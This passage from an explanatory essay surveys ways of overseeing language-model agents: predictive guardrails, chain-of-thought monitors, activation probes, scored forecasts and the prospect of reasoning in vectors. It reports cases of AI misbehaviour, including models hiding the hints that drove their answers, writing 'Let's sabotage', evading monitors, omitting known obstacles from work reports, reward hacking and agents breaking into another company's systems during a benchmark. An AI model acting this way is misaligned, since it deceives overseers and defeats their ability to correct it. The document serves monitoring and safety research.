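Developers of language-model agents have tried to prevent this with *predictive guardrails*, which forecast the consequences of a proposed action and warn the agent or block the action. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements. In the first, agents worked without a guardrail. In the second, they could consult a world model and were free to ignore its advice. In the third, a gate checked eligible actions and blocked any that the world model rated too risky, and the agent had to propose another.

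The researchers tested four language models as agents on digital office tasks and simulated household chores. On the digital tasks, they scored safety adherence by how well an agent stayed within its permissions and the rules on sharing information. Both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Agent | Safety with no guardrail | Safety with advice | Safety with blocking | Completion with no guardrail | Completion with advice | Completion with blocking |
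|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

Advice changed safety scores by between −3.41 and +2.61 points. Some of this variation is probably chance, since Qwen's score without a guardrail varied by about 2 points between sets of runs. But advice does seem to make Qwen less safe, since it lowered Qwen's safety score in all three sets, including two in which a different language model made the predictions.

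Blocking improved safety for every agent on the digital tasks, including by 8.29 points for Qwen and 5.78 for GPT-5.6-Terra. But task completion fell by 4.66 points for Terra and 8.43 for GLM, and blocking used 6.31 times as many tokens as running without a guardrail. Blocking did less well on household chores, where the share of attempts confirmed to be both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents.

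The advice had little effect partly because agents often did not ask for it. They consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. Terra never consulted it in household tasks. Qian and colleagues had already found that agents often leave even a perfect simulator unused. When agents did ask for advice on digital tasks, they usually changed their next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%. In one case, an agent about to file a compliance report received a forecast of zero risk. It filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

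The predictions were often poor. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded tasks and found that a model could have high overall accuracy but miss many risky actions. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, for example, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Several models also missed more risks when they had to predict beyond the current action.

To find out whether the content of the predictions mattered, the researchers corrupted it. These are the results for Qwen on digital tasks:

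| Feedback to the agent and gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions with blocking | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgment reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a sandbox copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety was higher with irrelevant explanations than with normal ones. Prediction may still have contributed, because the gate received the original judgment of whether the action was risky in four of the five kinds of corruption, including this one. Blocking can therefore improve safety without a useful explanation, though the agent then finishes less of its work. Gemini's scores fell on both measures when its explanations were irrelevant, so the content matters to some agents.

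Reversing the risk judgment gave Qwen its highest safety score because the agent completed almost nothing and so had few chances to break rules. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but completed only 4.7% of the work. A guardrail's safety score therefore means little without the completion score.

The most discouraging result came from the sandbox test, in which the guardrail tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Qwen was no safer than with ordinary predictions. A correct forecast for one step does not prevent a violation at a later step, and the guardrail can find only the violations that its safety checks cover.

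A gate prevents the agent from skipping the check, but the agent can still propose actions without taking account of why the last one failed. In one household task, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip, and the world model's feedback was to switch the strip off. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, and the agent proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through. The attempt failed both its safety check and its task.

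All the predictors in these experiments were language models, and by default the same model acted as both agent and predictor, so the two could easily share a blind spot. Zhao and colleagues did not test a separately learned transition model like the one in V-JEPA 2-AC, whose planner picks each movement by comparing predicted results. Reversing those predictions would send the robot arm away from its target, so the planner depends on their content, whereas Qwen apparently ignored the content of the predictions it received. The Qwen-AgentWorld simulator was the closest thing in the study to a separate transition model. Its ability to catch risky actions held up comparatively well over longer predictions, but the researchers tested it only on recordings, not with a working agent.

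## Overseeing an agent whose knowledge stays in its network

Most supervisors in 2026 have no transition table to audit. Their database agent is a language model, and whatever it has learned about faulty copies is somewhere in its weights. They still need to know what the agent expects an action to do, whether that expectation is correct, and whether it influenced the command. To find out, they can read the text the agent writes before it acts, read its activations, or ask it for a forecast and compare it with what happens.

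### Reading the agent's reasoning

A modern language model usually generates working text, called a *chain of thought*, before it acts. The database agent might write, "The row counts match, but this tool has skipped locked tables before, so I should compare the contents first." A monitor, usually a second language model, takes this text and the agent's commands as input and flags anything suspicious. The operators can then block the command, substitute a safer one or investigate.

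In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why a model's chain of thought should contain useful information about its reasoning. A transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers and then outputs one token. Information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one during that pass, so the network can return an intermediate result to its first layer only by writing it out. If a problem takes 1,000 successive steps, each requiring one layer, a network with 100 layers needs at least ten passes and must carry intermediate results forward through the text nine times.

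On hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually understand the text because pretraining on human writing gives the network a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. Developers also tend to reward reasoning models only for the final result, so the models are under little direct pressure to make the text look good. Researchers have found remarks as frank as "Let's sabotage" in models' chains of thought.

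The argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text, and that may not include the part that matters to a supervisor. On easier tasks, the model writes out its reasoning only by habit, and Korbak and colleagues do not consider monitoring robust if it depends on habit. The database decision is an easy task. Judging whether a 5% risk justifies a check takes only a few steps, so a capable model can probably do it in a single pass without writing anything about it. This kind of monitoring would be better suited to planning the migration of forty linked databases.

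### How often the text reflects what drove the action

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe monitoring as dependent on five conditions. The chain of thought has to exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people have to be able to read it, it has to match the model's computation, the monitor has to catch harmful behavior, and the chain of thought has to reveal something the actions don't. They audited the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No company reported on all five conditions, though each condition was covered by at least one company.

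The third condition, *faithfulness*, is the hardest to test. A model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may also need the extra tokens for computation that the words do not describe. Researchers test for the first problem by planting a hint that changes the model's answer and checking whether the text mentions the hint. They test for the second by corrupting the text and checking whether the answer changes.

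In a 2025 hint test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article. These figures probably understate how faithful the models' written reasoning is. The same article describes later work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model citing it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, though the experiment used only one type of hint.

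Two newer measures are closer to what a supervisor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by how much the written reasoning helps someone predict the model's behavior in a similar case. For the database agent, someone would read its reasoning about one migration and predict what it would do if the data were worth a tenth as much. If the reasoning described the agent's real reasons, these predictions should be more accurate than predictions made without it.

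To measure *monitorability*, researchers change something that alters the model's answer and ask a monitor to detect the influence from the text alone. The score is

(share of influenced cases that the monitor detects) × (share of other cases that it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags every case scores zero, since its verdicts don't depend on the text. As the paper's title indicates, training a model to reason more briefly does not always harm either property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which any capable language model grades whether the text is legible and covers the reasoning behind the answer. This check can reveal drift into private notation like GPT-6 Astra's game notes, but it can miss a false justification that is legible and complete.

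In a simulation run by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the agent's actions. It missed 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. OpenAI has published neither the number of records nor an explanation. The agent's justifications may have misled the monitor, and the institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. In other tests, monitors that read the chain of thought caught problems that they missed when they saw only the actions. Anyone who deploys such a monitor should therefore test it with and without the chain of thought, and ideally use a monitor from a different developer.

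The text is also becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it has more control over that text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra complied 60.9% of the time when told to change how it reasoned in chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In some adversarial tests, Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors.

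Yet OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If the monitor relies on written reasoning, some of this difference could arise because Astra's reasoning text is less informative. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other tests, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is hard to judge.

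A supervisor without time to read the agent's full reasoning will read its final report, which may omit problems. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A database agent with this tendency might report that the migration was finished without mentioning that the verification tool had crashed.

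### Reading activations

Developers can read a model's activations whether or not it writes anything. The probes described earlier can run as monitors, scoring the activations at each step for one property that the developers chose in advance. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining networks, reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its score without doing the intended task. The company's probes look for this signal in real time.

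Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is dangerous, and the probe detects 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 1,000 deletions, it will raise about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. It will also miss a tenth of the dangerous deletions. The alarms would be useful for deciding what to review, but a poor basis for blocking commands automatically.

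A probe answers only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes a list of activations x and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, takes only the description and produces a new list x̂:

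x → description → x̂

Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make x̂ as close as possible to x, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main examples with independent methods.

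Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, partly to check whether the model recognized that it was being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translated activations showed this recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning hardly ever mentioned it in most of them. Someone who reads only a model's reasoning can therefore miss facts that the model represents about its situation.

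Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a simpler tool, a "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The original lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect later computation and averages the estimates over many places in the text, some of which produce mostly noise. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate concepts the model used in its reasoning.

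A lens applied to the database agent might return "incomplete" and "backup" just before the deletion. A supervisor would have good reason to pause the command, but would not know whether the agent had judged the copy incomplete, had considered and dismissed that possibility, or was processing the word from a manual. A verbalizer could produce a clearer sentence, but it might add a plausible detail of its own. To find out whether the representation affects the command, researchers would have to edit it and run the agent again, as they did with Othello-GPT. Even a correct reading of one layer may not predict the action, because later layers can override it, as they overrode correct look-ahead in the chess network.

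Developers are giving such tools higher priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team now puts less effort into fully explaining networks and more into safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Google DeepMind's team had already turned similarly towards practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

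More complete explanations may still be possible. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes work by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the individual units, or neurons, in the early language model GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this will give a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something different in combination with others. The method also hasn't been tested on a leading model, which has millions of neurons.

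Investigations still depend heavily on text. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and that their 91-page report never mentions activations. By then they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI was not running its monitor for written reasoning at the time, but says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Monitoring written reasoning, a simpler method than reading activations, would apparently have been enough in this case.

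### Asking for a forecast and scoring it

A supervisor can also ask the agent for a probability before it acts. The request should name an event that people can check later, such as "What is the chance that this copy is incomplete?" The program logs the answer, records what happened and compares the two over many cases. Unlike the other methods, this requires no access to hidden reasoning or activations.

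Let q be the forecast, and let I be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score*, which *Internalizing the Future* also used in its reward, is (q − I)², and lower is better. If the event's true probability is p, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from chance and the second from the error in the forecast.

Suppose the agent has absorbed the misleading 1.8% from administrators' records, while the true risk of an incomplete copy is 5%. Its average score would be 0.0485, barely worse than the best possible 0.0475. Counting incomplete copies shows the mistake more clearly. Among 200 copies, an average of 10 would be incomplete, compared with the 3.6 implied by the forecast. An auditor who rejects the forecast after finding eight or more would catch the error 79% of the time. If the risk really were 1.8%, the same rule would wrongly reject the forecast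 only 3% of the time. The engineers can check every copy without deleting anything.

A forecast can be right on average but of little use. In the earlier example, half the copies were small, with a 1% risk, and half were large, with a 9% risk. An agent that always answered 5% would pass the auditor's count, but its answers would not show which copies needed checking. Its average score would be 0.0475, compared with 0.0459 for an agent that distinguished small copies from large ones. Auditors should therefore also score forecasts separately for different kinds of cases.

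Existing results suggest that such forecasts are far from perfect. Even after prediction training, the Qwen-AgentWorld agent got more than a fifth of its explicit predictions on terminal tasks wrong, and several of the models Zhao and colleagues tested missed many risky actions. Forecasts of rare risks are also the hardest to score, because confirming that a risk is very low takes thousands of cases, as it does for the table.

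Also, if the agent deletes only when it forecasts a low risk, nobody learns what would have happened in the other cases. Checking every copy answers the question about copies even in those cases, but nobody can check what would have happened if the agent had sent an email it decided not to send.

The score also doesn't show whether the forecast influenced the action. A network might give an accurate estimate when asked but choose its command by habit. Asking first may even change the behavior, because the question draws the agent's attention to the risk. The supervisor can check for a mismatch by varying the value of the data, as in the procedure for recovering probabilities from choices. An agent that minimizes expected loss and puts the risk at 5% should start verifying when the data is worth about 20. If it says 5% but deletes an unchecked copy when the data is worth 200, its choice implies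 a risk below 0.6%. Either the decision isn't based on the forecast, or the agent values the data far less than its owner does.

### The same questions for a separate model

A separate transition table answers all three questions more directly, provided that the planner really uses it:

| | What does the agent expect? | Is it correct? | Did it drive the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate table and planner | Read the entry: 0.05 | Compare it with records | Yes, if only the planner can issue commands; change the entry and replan |
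| Written reasoning | Usually a remark, such as "the copy may be incomplete" | Check any claim that is specific enough | Edit the text and see whether the command changes |
| Activations | A concept, a score or a translated sentence | Compare readings with cases where the state is known | Edit the activations and run the agent again |
| Scored forecasts | A number, for any event the supervisor names | Compare many forecasts with outcomes | Vary the stakes and see whether the choices match the number |

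The last column shows the main difference. With the table, the design determines which prediction the decision depends on. Someone has to test a language model for this on each kind of decision, because a result for database migrations may not hold for payments. Editing the written reasoning is the easiest of these tests, but it can mislead, because an agent may follow a forecast pasted into its text even if it would normally decide without one.

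Developers have reasons to withhold an agent's raw reasoning, because competitors could train on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government evaluators. A company that rents an agent to manage its databases may get neither the raw reasoning nor the activations, so it could examine only the agent's forecasts, commands and results.

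The methods work better together because they fail for different reasons. If the agent forecasts a 1% risk and doesn't mention the copy in its reasoning, but has strong activations for "incomplete", the disagreement is a reason to stop and check. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a false belief in the weights would affect the forecast, the reasoning and the activations alike. Only comparing forecasts with outcomes would expose it.

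### Words and hidden states

The table is an easy case for explicit models because people chose its states. Many learned planners, including MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC, work in a *latent space*, where the state is represented by lists of numbers with no assigned meanings. A supervisor who wants to know whether V-JEPA 2-AC predicts that an arm will knock over a glass can retrieve the predicted features, but would need a trained decoder or probe to work out from them what happens to the glass. A language-model agent that made the same prediction might write that the glass will fall.

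A language model can also mention things that no designer thought to include. The transition table had no entry for the payroll software that still read the old database. An agent trained on thousands of accounts of failed migrations may ask, unprompted, what else uses the database. This is an advantage in office work, where supervisors rarely know all the relevant variables in advance.

But every movement that the latent planner V-JEPA 2-AC makes depends on the features it predicts, whereas a written sentence may not have influenced an agent's action. Operators can also automatically compare each prediction with the features of the next camera image, even if they cannot interpret either. Written sentences are often too vague to score.

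For most supervisors, the language-model agent is easier to oversee today. They can notice an odd remark without training a decoder, and can ask follow-up questions in English. The latent planner is easier to test, which matters more when the task is narrow and the agent makes the same prediction thousands of times. This judgment does not apply to every agent with a learned model. Dreamer 4 predicts compressed images that people can look at, but it acts without generating any. A MuZero that followed only its policy network would be just as hard to question.

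### Reasoning in vectors

The advantage of words would shrink or disappear if language models stopped writing down their intermediate steps. Developers have a motive to let this happen. At the end of each pass, a network compresses its result into one token, which carries at most 17 bits of information if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Just before choosing the token, the network holds a list of numbers, or *vector*, that might have 5,000 entries of 16 bits each. That gives it room for 80,000 bits, though much of that is redundant. Feeding the vector straight back into the network would avoid the compression but leave no text of those steps to read.

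A less radical design repeats some of the layers before each token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The computation is now eight layers deep, although the network still has only four layers of weights. In general,

depth = layers used once + (repeated layers × number of repeats)

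which here is 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. By the argument of Korbak and colleagues, a deeper pass needs fewer handovers through the text. The problem with 1,000 successive steps required nine handovers in a network 100 layers deep, but would require only four at a depth of 200.

According to Davies and Bearman, press reports have suggested that GPT-6 Astra has repeated layers of this kind, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astral Codex Ten takes him to mean that repeating layers is no worse for oversight than adding more layers, which developers had done for years without much objection. That is a fair reply to the claim that repetition is dangerous in itself, but it is less reassuring about the trend toward greater depth, which reduces a model's need to write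 things down however developers achieve it.

Astral Codex Ten also explains why nobody repeats the layers until the problem is solved. Each repetition takes computation that could have gone into more tokens, and repeated layers add no new knowledge. Pretraining also teaches a network to reason from examples of people reasoning on paper, and no comparable collection exists for reasoning in vectors. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in vectors, but Davies and Bearman found no leading model confirmed to bypass text entirely.

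Architecture explains only part of the decline. Inc. Russia reports that, in a study, OpenAI attributed the change between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra to training methods and efforts to save computation, as well as to design and greater ability. Earlier OpenAI work found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The small model is easier to monitor but costs more to run, so developers who prefer readable reasoning may have to pay more for every request.

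*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what developers would need in order to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, on a model's written reasoning. Leading models would have to keep reasoning in text that a monitor can follow, and developers would have to establish that the models cannot cause a catastrophe without reasoning in text. If models reasoned in vectors instead, another model might translate the vectors back into text. Anthropic's verbalizer is an early attempt at this, but people can check a translation only where they already know what the vector should contain. ARC described this difficulty for reporters that read a world model's hidden state.

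A language model that reasoned entirely in vectors would be harder to oversee than MuZero in one respect, because it would have no separate component for predicting the results of actions. MuZero's hidden states are just as unreadable, but an engineer can run its dynamics function on any candidate action to see what reward it predicts. A supervisor could still ask the language model for forecasts and score them, but would have no written reasoning to suggest which questions to ask.
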